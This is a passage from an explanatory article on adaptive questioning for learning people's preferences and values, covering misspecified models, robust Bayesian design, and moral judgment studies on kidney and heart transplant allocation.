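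The definition concerns what happens after many questions, but in a short interview, as real ones are, random variation in the answers can matter more than bias. In the straight-line example, if the answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, asking only at $x=1$ gives better predictions on average than random questions for up to about ten questions. After that, random questions do better. A ten-question survey with a somewhat wrong model may still benefit from adaptive design, while a longer one may not.

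### Simulated people choosing gambles

The experiment most relevant to values concerns risky choices. Sloman and colleagues generated 200 random gambles, each with a chance $p$ of winning an amount $G$ and otherwise a loss of $\ell$. A simulated person either accepts the gamble or takes nothing. The researchers' model is a simple version of expected utility theory with one unknown parameter, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1:

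$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,\ell^{\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\epsilon V}}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets how closely choices follow values, as $\beta$ did for the city grant. The simulated people instead follow cumulative prospect theory:

$$V = w(p)\,G^{\alpha} - w(1-p)\,\Lambda\,\ell^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}.$$

They distort probabilities through $w$ and multiply losses by $\Lambda$, which ranged from 1 to 2.

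With $\epsilon$ at 1, a simulated person with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\Lambda$ at 1.5 accepts an even chance of winning $25 or losing $16 only 39% of the time. No value of $\alpha$ in the researchers' model can produce this, because under expected utility theory the larger gain always outweighs the smaller loss, so the probability of accepting stays at 50% or above. The model comes closest when $\alpha$ is near zero, where the size of the prizes hardly matters. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it predicts 51% for this gamble, but only 57% for an even chance of winning $100 or losing $1, which this person accepts 98% of the time. Fitting the model to an interview full of close bets would push $\alpha$ down and make its predictions for easy bets worse, whereas fitting it to a representative mixture would produce a compromise between the two kinds of bet.

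The researchers ran 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 questions each, starting from a flat prior on $\alpha$, and measured how well the fitted model predicted choices on all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions led to about equally accurate predictions by the end, but adaptive questions reached that accuracy sooner. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. As with the lines and curves, bias was generally greater when the model was more misspecified, though the relationship was weaker.

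This is a harsher test than the check on DOSE, in which the assumed and true utility functions were similar. It may be too harsh, since few researchers would describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number. But expected utility theory was the standard account of risky choice for decades, and researchers have tested their formulas for moral judgments far less.

### Why assuming more noise helps

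When Sloman and colleagues raised the linear model's assumed noise from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000, the bias disappeared. Assuming more noise could help by changing the questions or the predictions. To find out which, they repeated the experiment with the higher noise assumption but used the questions selected under the lower one, and the bias shrank by nearly the same amount. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the predictions. Assuming more noise spreads the predictions more widely, so the true answers fall inside them more often.

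The same change, made by cutting $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1, removed the bias in the gamble experiment. In another test, the researchers fitted a straight-line model to yes-or-no answers that followed a curve. Adaptive questions did worse than random ones at all three noise levels tested, although the bias was smaller when the model assumed more noise.

This remedy reduces overconfidence more than it improves the estimate. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by the probability the model had assigned to the actual answers, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In the straight-line example, the extra penalty for using a slope of 1 instead of 0.75 is $0.0208/(2\sigma^2)$. It falls from about 1 to 0.01 when the assumed standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1. But with a flat prior, the estimated slope is still 1, and the prediction for a half-fair plan is still twice the true value. A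 city that used the slope to choose between plans would still make the same choices.

Assuming more noise also means that each answer changes the estimate less. A researcher who assumes ten times the noise needs 100 times as many questions to reach the same stated precision. In the earlier city grant example, cutting the consistency parameter to a tenth of its value would reduce question A's expected gain from 0.35 bits to about 0.006.

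A researcher could estimate the noise level from the data, as DOSE does when it estimates each person's consistency. Sloman and colleagues leave this for future work. Estimating the noise would help if the wrong model made people's answers look erratic, but when every question is at $x=1$, the resident's answers look perfectly consistent with the line.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, work out which parts of the error a better choice of questions could reduce. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best-fitting version of the model, and $\hat f$ the version that the researcher estimates from the answers. Averaged over the situations that the researcher wants to predict, the squared error is

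$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f^*)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^*)^2]}_{\text{misspecification bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]}_{\text{estimation bias}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)]}_{\text{cross term}}.$$

In the straight-line example, $f^*$ is $x^2$, $\bar f$ is $0.75x$ and $\hat f$ is $x$, which gives

$$0.0333 = 0.0125 + 0.0208 + 0.$$

No choice of questions can remove the 0.0125, because no straight line through zero does better. The 0.0208 comes from asking only at $x=1$. The cross term is zero because the errors of a least-squares line are uncorrelated with $x$.

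In nonlinear models the cross term can matter. Suppose a resident values a certain plan at 0.5 and the best-fitting model predicts 0.7. If the researcher's estimate is 0.8, the two errors are in the same direction and the squared error is $0.04+0.01+0.04=0.09$. If the estimate is 0.6, it is equally far from the best-fitting model's prediction, but the errors partly cancel and the squared error is $0.04+0.01-0.04=0.01$. Tang and colleagues call the first case amplification and the second de-amplification. Over all situations together, cancelling can at most offset the estimation bias, because by definition no version of the model has a smaller overall error than the best-fitting one.

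They also derive an upper limit on the error. Unrepresentative questions raise this limit by multiplying the damage from a wrong model. The multiplier is the largest ratio of how common a situation is in use to how common it is among the questions. If one type of plan makes up 10% of the city's decisions but only 1% of the questions, the multiplier is at least ten.

Their selection rule, R-IDeA, multiplies the expected information gain of each question by two other factors:

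$$\text{score}(x) = \mathrm{EIG}(x)\times\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{D_{\text{with }x}}{D_{\text{without }x}}\right)\times S(x).$$

$D$ measures how far the set of questions is from the mixture of situations the researcher wants to predict. When $\lambda$ is 1, a question that leaves this distance unchanged scores zero, and one that reduces it by a fifth keeps a fifth of its information score. A smaller $\lambda$ puts less weight on representativeness.

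The factor $S(x)$ favors questions where the current estimate is far from the best-fitting model, so that an answer is likely to move the estimate closer to that model. The best-fitting model is unknown, so the program trains a substitute that fits the answers so far while disagreeing with the current estimate. $S(x)$ rises with the size of the disagreement, relative to a threshold $\tau$. Tang and colleagues offer a theorem to justify this, but the size of the disagreement doesn't determine whether the errors of the best-fitting model and the current estimate have the same sign. If the truth is 0, the best fit is −1 and the estimate is 2, the disagreement is large and the errors have opposite signs. The support for this factor therefore comes from the simulations.

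They ran three, none of which involved preferences:

- In the first, they fitted a line to a quadratic curve with ten questions. R-IDeA predicted best, followed by a version without $S(x)$, and both beat random questions and ordinary adaptive ones.
- In the second, they used 30 measurements to locate two sources of sound, with wrong assumptions about the strength of the signal. R-IDeA did best in the main comparison but worse than random questions when $\lambda$ was 1.
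- In the third, they chose ten times to take blood samples, using a wrong model of how the body absorbs a drug. R-IDeA did best when $\lambda$ was 1 but worse than random questions when it was 0.25.

When the model was right, R-IDeA lost little or no accuracy. But $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are hard to choose, since a value that worked well in one problem did badly in another. In a simulation, researchers can see which setting worked because they know the truth, but an interviewer would have to guess. The interviewer would also need to know in advance what mixture of decisions the city will face.

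The simulations also leave some doubt about why the rule works. In the sound and drug problems, R-IDeA chose less representative questions than any other method and still predicted best. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence for the de-amplifying factor. That is plausible, but the result suggests that representativeness matters less than their upper limit implies.

### What other remedies cost

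The last column of the table gives a rough comparison, based on the straight-line example, of how many questions the researcher needs to estimate the value of a perfectly fair plan. Each entry is a multiple of the number needed to reach the same stated precision by always asking at $x=1$.

| Approach | Estimated slope | Mean squared error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask at x = 1 | 1.00 | 0.0333 | 1 |
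| Same questions, assuming ten times the noise | 1.00 | 0.0333 | 100 |
| Half at x = 1, half random | 0.94 | 0.0242 | 1.5 |
| Half at x = 1, half random, reweighted | 0.75 | 0.0125 | 6 |
| All random | 0.75 | 0.0125 | 3 |
| Add a curved term to the model | none | 0 | 2 |

Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory questions. In this example, making half of the questions random lowers the slope only to 0.94, because an answer at $x=1$ has three times the influence of an average random answer. Random questions are more useful for detecting a wrong model than for correcting it. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer to a single question at $x=0.5$ will typically be 2.5 standard deviations below the prediction. Sloman and colleagues also recommend formal tests for misspecification, but these need answers from more than one part of the range.

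Reweighting weights each answer by the ratio of how common its situation is in use to how common it is among the questions. Tang and colleagues describe it as an effective correction for unrepresentative data. Here it recovers the best slope, but only by giving the answers at $x=1$ practically no weight, which wastes half of the interview. The researcher would have done better to ask only random questions. Reweighting wastes less of the interview when the adaptive questions are only mildly unrepresentative, but it can't help with situations that the researcher never asked about.

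A richer model offers the best trade-off in the table. If the researcher assumes $y = cx + dx^2$, an adaptive rule splits its questions between $x=0.5$ and $x=1$ and recovers the true curve. This works because the researcher added exactly the right term. When nobody knows which term is missing, Sloman and colleagues suggest Gaussian processes, which fit a flexible curve whose shape depends on the data. But a flexible curve usually has no parameter that corresponds to a trait. The city could predict which plan a resident would choose, but couldn't get the weight they give to fairness directly from the model.

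Another approach is to trust each answer a little less. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace Bayes's rule with a more general one that can reduce the influence of suspicious data, and use it both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. In its simplest form, the researcher raises the probability of each answer to a power $\omega$ below 1:

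$$p(\theta\mid y,x) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^{\omega}.$$

When the resident said yes to question A in the city grant example, the probabilities of the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 became 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. If $\omega$ were 0.6, they would become 0.14, 0.36 and 0.51.

Barlas and colleagues tried this in a simulated preference task. In each of ten questions, a simulated person compared two baskets of three goods and marked on a scale how strongly they preferred one. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs.

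| Condition | Ordinary adaptive | Discounted answers, adaptive questions | Discounted answers, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.131 |
| 40% chance that an answer is corrupted | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| More noise than the model assumes | 0.346 | 0.322 | 0.354 |

Discounting the answers clearly helped when many of them were corrupted. Choosing the questions adaptively added almost nothing. The differences between the last two columns are small compared with their standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03. Ten adaptive questions took more than two hours to compute on eight processor cores, which is far too long with a person waiting, while the random version took 80 minutes.

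Discounting can increase error when the model is right. In a drug problem with $\omega$ at 0.2, it raised the average error from 1.40 with ordinary adaptive design to 1.98. Barlas and colleagues tested discounting only with corrupted answers and wrong assumptions about noise, not with a wrong formula for preferences. In the straight-line example, discounting has the same effect as assuming more noise, and the slope stays at 1.

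They included R-IDeA in some of their tests, with mixed results. When they corrupted answers in a line-fitting problem, R-IDeA's error was 3.16, compared with 2.70 for ordinary adaptive design. In a similar test on the drug problem, R-IDeA had a smaller error than ordinary adaptive design but was much more overconfident. Tang and colleagues designed R-IDeA to handle wrong formulas, so these tests don't show that it fails at its intended task. However, an interviewer can't know in advance which kind of error to expect.

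Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, criticize earlier robust methods as ad hoc because those methods put a different updating rule into the usual score without a coherent account of misspecification. They instead have the researcher pick the question with the highest worst-case value, which leads to a modified version of expected information gain. This approach is generally less efficient when the original model is right, because the researcher gives up some expected information to guard against cases that don't occur.

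The tests by Sloman, Tang, Barlas and their colleagues all used simulated data, so they can't show how much these remedies would help with the mistakes researchers actually make about people.

### When the prior is wrong

A wrong prior is usually easier to overcome than a wrong model. As long as the prior gives the true parameter values some probability, enough answers will bring the estimate to them, whereas a wrong model has no true parameter values.

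In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman and colleagues measured how quickly adaptive design recovers from a wrong prior. In a simulated ability test of 31 questions, adaptive design with a wrong prior ended up with stronger evidence for the true ability than a fixed list of questions with the right prior. In a simulated memory experiment with 100 trials, the fixed list with the right prior generally did better than adaptive design with a badly wrong one. When both methods started with the same prior, adaptive design did better in both simulations.

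A wrong prior does more harm when the researcher is choosing between theories than when they are estimating a theory's parameters. A theory's predictions are an average over its possible parameter values, weighted by the prior, while the predictions for any single parameter value don't depend on the prior. If the prior is wrong, data from people who follow one theory may look more like the predictions for the other. Adaptive design then picks the questions where these mistaken predictions differ most, and so collects misleading evidence faster. In simulations with the power and exponential models of forgetting, this happened even with priors that looked neutral.

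Sloman and colleagues point out that the same danger arises whenever the quantity of interest doesn't fully determine the answers. An interview carries this danger if the researcher scores questions only by what they reveal about a resident's fairness weight while the resident's consistency is also unknown. Learning a fairness weight is therefore the safer kind of problem only if the scoring covers every unknown parameter.

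For estimating parameters, the simplest protection is a prior that spreads probability widely over the possible values. In the ability test, estimates generally reached the true value faster with priors like this than with narrower wrong ones. Wide priors are less efficient than an accurate prior, and they don't reliably solve the problem of choosing between theories. Sloman and colleagues also recommend simulating the whole experiment with several different populations before running it. This takes computing time but doesn't require asking participants any questions, and it shows whether the procedure would still reach the right conclusion if the real participants differed from the prior.

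They had hoped that scoring questions by what they reveal about the theory and its parameters together would also help, but it did not consistently improve results in their simulations.

One remedy researchers have tried with people is to spend part of the interview improving the prior. In a 2016 experiment on delayed rewards, Cavagnaro and colleagues gave each participant 80 trials, using the first 60 to estimate the parameters of the competing theories and the last 20 to tell the theories apart. Using earlier participants' answers to set the prior for later ones would save questions, as Kim and colleagues found in a 2014 study of perception. But people who answered the same way could then get different questions and estimates depending on who came before them, which Sloman and colleagues consider unfair in settings such as educational testing.

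## Moral judgments about who should receive a kidney

A donated kidney often suits several patients but can go to only one. Medical facts don't settle the choice, because people disagree about how much it should matter that a patient has waited longer or has relatives to support. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere have asked members of the public about such choices for several years, because software that helps allocate organs would need to account for what people think is fair. Their results can be used to check whether moral judgments meet the assumptions behind adaptive questions.

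Participants see two imaginary patients and say which one should get the kidney. This pair comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

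Participants chose patient A 63% of the time. The usual choice model is the same as the one for the city grant, but with more features. Each patient $x$ gets a priority score $u(x)=\sum_j w_j x_j$, where the weights $w_j$ are the latent parameters.

### Two adaptive methods against random questions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested adaptive questions on simulated people whose preferences were unstable, noisy or different in form from the assumed model. Each simulated person weighed between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. Accuracy was the share of 1,000 new comparisons in which the fitted model correctly predicted which patient the simulated person chose, averaged over 50 simulated people.

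They tried two adaptive methods. The near-tie method estimates the weights after each answer, searches 1,000 random pairs of patients, and picks the pair with the closest scores as the next question. If one dependent counts as much as five years of life under the current estimate, the next question might compare a patient with one more dependent to a patient with five more years to gain.

The Bayesian method uses a Gaussian process, which gives each pair an expected gap in score and a standard deviation $s$ that expresses the uncertainty about that gap. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain. When the expected gap is zero, their formula for the gain simplifies to

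$$1-\frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2+C^2}}\ \text{bits}, \qquad C\approx 1.04,$$

with $s$ measured in units of the response noise. If $s$ is 0, the patients are certainly tied and the question is worth nothing. If $s$ is 1 it is worth 0.28 bits, and if $s$ is 3 it is worth 0.67. The near-tie method ignores $s$, so it can't distinguish a pair that is certainly tied from one that might turn out to be lopsided.

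The baseline method chose pairs at random, and the final weights were fitted in the same way for all three methods. When the simulated people met every assumption, both adaptive methods beat the baseline in every test. The table shows the results when the simulated people violated at least one assumption.

| Simulated person | Bayesian questions | Near-tie questions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes weights early, 5 features | ahead of random within 10–20 questions of the change | slower to recover |
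| Changes weights drastically at question 20 or 30, 10 features | level with random or behind | level with random or behind |
| Drops all but the four most important features | ahead | ahead |
| Follows if-then rules, few features | level or behind | level or behind |
| Follows if-then rules, many features | slightly ahead after 30 questions | no clear advantage |
| Uses a few interactions between features | ahead after 30 questions | ahead after 30 questions |
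| Uses many features the researcher left out | little or no advantage | little or no advantage |
| Has noisy responses | ahead, even with a lot of noise | ahead only with little noise |
| Has noisy preferences | about level | about level |

Late changes of mind did the most damage. If someone changes their mind at question 30 of 50, the old answers still outnumber the new ones at the end. This is a problem even when questions are chosen at random, but an adaptive method has also used the old answers to decide what to ask next.

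When the model was wrong, adaptive questions mostly lost their advantage over random ones but were seldom worse. The effect was milder than in the simulated gambles of the previous section, where adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions.

### Noise in the response and noise in the preference

With response noise, the person has fixed weights but makes random errors when comparing the two scores. With preference noise, the weights vary from one question to the next, as if the person cared more about dependents at one moment and more about waiting time at another.

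A researcher can get clearer answers by comparing patients who differ more. Suppose someone gives one feature a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.4. If patient A is one point better on the first feature and patient B one point better on the second, A's weighted score is 0.2 higher. With response noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the person chooses A 58% of the time. If both differences are five points, A's score is 1 higher and the person chooses A 84% of the time.

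Larger differences don't make choices more consistent when there is preference noise. If each weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the person chooses A 68% of the time whether the differences are one point or five. This is because larger differences increase A's lead and the effect of the varying weights by the same factor.

That probably explains much of the pattern in the table. The Bayesian method tends to choose pairs of patients with large differences because its estimates for them are more uncertain, and these differences are large enough to outweigh response noise. The near-tie method often chooses patients who are almost identical, so noise determines the answer. Neither method can overcome preference noise just by choosing patients who differ more.

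The simulated people were unrealistic in some ways. Their weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, so with real patient features, half of them would have given a patient lower priority because the transplant would add years of life. Some also replaced all their weights at once, which few real people are likely to do during an interview. Keswani and colleagues say that better evidence will require real people to answer both adaptive and random comparisons. Such a study looks practical. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) already used adaptive questions to ask online workers which COVID-19 patients should have priority.

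### How stable people's answers are

The kidney studies show how much real people's answers vary. In the larger of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least 300 comparisons.

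The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched their more common choice. On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99%. On three contested pairs, including the one shown above, it was between 86% and 88%. Someone with a stability of 86% would answer differently on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

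Carelessness doesn't explain these inconsistent answers well. On the contested pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds otherwise. Answers were also less stable when a person's estimated scores for the two patients were close.

Adaptive methods select these close calls. This can still be reasonable, because a yes-or-no answer that is right 86% of the time can provide up to 0.42 bits of information. But the 86% is an average that includes people for whom the pair was not close. An adaptive interview would select the pairs that are close for each person, and if reliability on those pairs fell to 70%, an answer could provide at most 0.12 bits.

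Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Logistic models from two sessions of the same person agreed on an average of 83% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 78%. The gap is small, but 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. When the researchers simulated people who followed one rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89%. The instability of real people therefore accounts for perhaps six points of disagreement, some of which could be response noise with no change in the underlying weights.

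Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar amount of instability in a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*. The 404 people they analyzed, who completed three to five sessions, departed from their usual answer to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but didn't complete three sessions, which shows how hard it is to keep people in a study with repeated sessions.

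The researchers divided the 404 participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. The 147 people above the median on both relied more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on, much like the simulated people who dropped features. They may have been tired or have worked out what they cared about, and their choices alone don't show which. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The 153 people below the median on both measures were much harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for those above the median on both.

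Repeating pairs also can't show whether the instability is response noise or preference noise, because both make answers to close pairs inconsistent. Based on the calculation with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a researcher could test this by repeating a close pair with every difference doubled. If the answers became more consistent, the problem would be mostly response noise, which Bayesian questions can handle.

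### Letting people say they can't decide

In nearly all these studies, participants had to choose one of the patients. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, reexamined 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney choices each, and found signs of indecision in 18. One participant, torn between ten years of life for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." However, the definition of indecision included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud, and only eight participants showed signs of it on two or more choices.

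They then simulated adaptive interviews with people who weighed five features and were sometimes undecided. When forced to choose, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important feature, or picked the patient most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Compared with decisions based on the true weights, decisions based on the estimated weights lost an average of 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst case for each set of weights, the loss was between 17% and 39%.

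Letting people report indecision made the interviews much more efficient. At a moderate level of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for people who always chose and whose choices followed the logistic formula exactly. A forced choice shows only which option the person probably favors, while "I can't decide" shows that the considerations on each side are roughly balanced. Discarding the undecided answers gave the worst result, a loss of 1.8%.

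These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might say they can't decide to avoid a difficult question. The simulations also used adaptive questions throughout, so they don't show how much the "can't decide" option would help with randomly chosen questions.

### Models of the rules people use

One reply to these problems is that the choice model is too crude and psychologists know enough to improve it. In interviews, people describe shortcuts that a weighted sum can't represent. Some care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Others count how many features favor each patient and choose the patient with more.

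Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build a model in two stages. People first simplify each feature and then compare the patients on the simplified features. In the basic version,

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j \big[h_j(x_j)-h_j(y_j)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic one. The curve $h_j$ replaces the fixed weight $w_j$, and the program learns its shape from the person's answers. For someone who cares only whether there are dependents, the curve jumps between zero and one and is flat after that. A fuller version lets the curve for one feature depend on the value of another.

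The researchers tested the model on 55 people from the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people who use shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On human data, the two-stage model improved on the ordinary logistic model by at most one percentage point. Its main benefit was a better description of how people decide. For one participant, it showed that any number of dependents counted about equally, and that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The logistic model predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% compared with 78%) but revealed neither rule.

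The small difference suggests that a weighted sum is not badly wrong for most kidney choices, which is partly good news for adaptive design. But the test used mostly random pairs, many of them easy. Two models that make similar predictions on easy pairs may differ on the close calls that an adaptive method would choose. The two-stage model was also trained on hundreds of answers per person. With only twenty, a researcher would need a strong prior about which shortcuts people use.

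### Choices that depend on the other options

People's choices also depend on what other options are available, which is called a context effect. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, London without the coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Under the usual formula, adding a worse version of the London trip shouldn't make the original more popular.

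*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains such effects without supposing that preferences change. In its model, people have only a noisy sense of what each option is worth, so they also compare the options feature by feature. If one London trip clearly beats the other, that is evidence that it is a good trip. The exact calculation is too slow for an interview, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They also built an extended version that learns how features affect one another's importance.

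They tested both versions on human choices among hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. On three of the datasets, the extended version scored between 4% and 6% lower than the usual logistic-type formula on a standard measure of prediction error. On cars, it scored 1% lower, and an existing model of context effects did best.

The choice of model made a much larger difference to the estimated values. In the voting district task, people judged which of two districts was more compact, and separate groups ranked whole sets of districts. The values inferred from the pairwise choices with the basic version ordered about 81% of pairs the same way as those rankings, compared with 58% for the usual formula and 50% for guessing. Two models can therefore predict choices about equally well and still give different estimates of what people value. The comparison covers only six sets of districts,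 and the researchers built knowledge about plausible parameter values into their own model.

De Peuter and colleagues also simulated adaptive interviews using the recorded answers of 75 people in the property study. For each person, the program chose 25 questions from the hundreds they had already answered. Both versions predicted the remaining answers better than the older models from the first question onward. All the models chose their questions adaptively, so the gain came from the choice model. It is unclear whether the gain would carry over to kidneys, because judging rents isn't a moral choice and a choice between two patients has no third option to act as a decoy.

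### Preferences that form during the interview

A better choice model helps only if people have a preference for it to describe. Many psychologists think that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, more people choose a medical treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die, and no choice model can determine which of the two answers is the real preference.

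Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish constructed preferences, which partly reflect what a person cares about, from answers people give without having a view. They recommend checking for both by repeating questions and varying the wording and order. In data on how harmful people judged various prompts to be, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the results depend on whose answers are included, but the removed raters did not necessarily lack opinions. They may have held unusual views or found the cases harder.

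Flanigan and Si describe another problem that, like these, affects any questionnaire. Some values concern the overall pattern of decisions, which a question about a single kidney can't capture. Suppose there are two kidneys, and either could go to the respondent's relative or to a stranger. The respondent cares a great deal about each patient getting one, and slightly favors the relative. When asked about one kidney, the respondent doesn't know where the other will go. Giving this one to the relative makes the outcome more equal if the other goes to the stranger, and less equal if it also goes to the relative. If the respondent treats both cases as equally likely, the effects on equality cancel out and they choose the relative. They answer the same way about the other kidney, so the researcher concludes that they care only about family. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons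 can reveal the weight of a value that cancels out in this way.

Adaptive questions create another difficulty when people form their preferences as they answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that choosing between two options can lead people to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An adaptive interview consists largely of choices where preferences are weak or uncertain, so it may change people's views more than random questions would. The kidney studies didn't test this.

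Order effects are also harder to remove from an adaptive interview. With a fixed set of questions, a researcher can shuffle the order for each participant, so that the effects tend to average out across the group. In an adaptive interview, the order depends on the answers. Suppose two people are equally unsure how many years of life should outweigh having a dependent. One happens to favor the patient with the dependent and next sees a rival who would gain 15 years, then 20. The other happens to favor the other patient and next sees a rival who would gain 5 years, then 3. If seeing large numbers makes ten years seem small, the first person will keep favoring dependents, and a chance difference in their first answers will look like a difference in values.

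### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the utility function itself. A utility function gives every option a number, so one of any two patients must score higher unless they are exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. Someone may then prefer neither patient without regarding them as equal. If the patients were exactly equal, one extra year of life for either would settle the choice, but a person torn between a parent and a much younger patient may remain just as torn after that change.

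The paper cites experiments in which people have gaps of this kind, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations. It suggests modeling a decision in three steps. People judge the options by each value separately, combine those judgments where they can, and then decide, leaving some pairs unranked. The paper offers this model as a proposal for research and doesn't test it on human choices.

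The kidney data suggest that the approximation is often good, since a weighted sum predicted about nine in ten choices. But gaps in a person's preferences matter more in an adaptive interview. Suppose someone can't choose between a patient with a dependent and a patient who has none but would gain 5 to 15 more years of life. If they answer at random within that range, the logistic model treats their answers as noise around a single tipping point, perhaps at 10 years. The procedure then keeps selecting questions with differences close to 10 years, where the person has no preference to report, whereas random questions would fall in the gap only occasionally.

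An interviewer can reduce these problems by letting people say they can't decide and by giving less weight to early answers, which Keswani and colleagues suggest when preferences take time to settle. The interviewer can also ask everyone the same few questions at the start and again, in a different order, at the end to see whether their views have shifted. Asking two questions twice would take up a fifth of a twenty-question interview.

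## Choosing goals for heart transplant allocation

Flanigan and Si showed that questions about one kidney at a time can miss values that concern the overall pattern of decisions. To avoid this problem, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole systems for allocating donor hearts, such as how many patients survive the wait and how far the hearts travel (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). They used adaptive questions to estimate the weight each person gave to each result, averaged the weights, and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly.

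### Asking about results instead of patients

In the US, regional organizations currently offer donated hearts to hospitals for their patients according to a fixed list of 68 priority tiers. The tiers are based on medical urgency, blood type and distance, and waiting time decides the order within each tier. According to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), these rules are mainly meant to reduce deaths among the sickest patients on the waiting list and don't directly optimize survival after a transplant.

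The planned replacement, called continuous distribution, scores each patient by a weighted sum of attributes. It is already used for lungs. To set the weights, officials invited anyone interested to say which of two attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more if all else is equal. Work on the version for hearts has stalled. In July 2025, the network that oversees US transplants recorded a federal order to pause it until further notice (OPTN, 2025). The network later said the main reason was concern about hospitals receiving organs out of sequence.

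Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, object that such questions ask people about means instead of ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list can't easily work out how much a formula should reward time spent waiting. Among the most urgent patients, nearly 14% of waitlist deaths come within a week of listing, before those patients have built up much waiting time, so rewarding it would do little for them even though it may seem fair. Anagnostides and colleagues would ask people only what the system should achieve and let a computer work out the rules.

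This suits people who judge a system by its results. It gives people no way to express the view that the patient who has waited longest has a claim to the next heart, whatever that does to the statistics. The researchers also chose the list of results, with advice from clinicians, and left out considerations, such as dependents, that mattered to many participants in the kidney studies.

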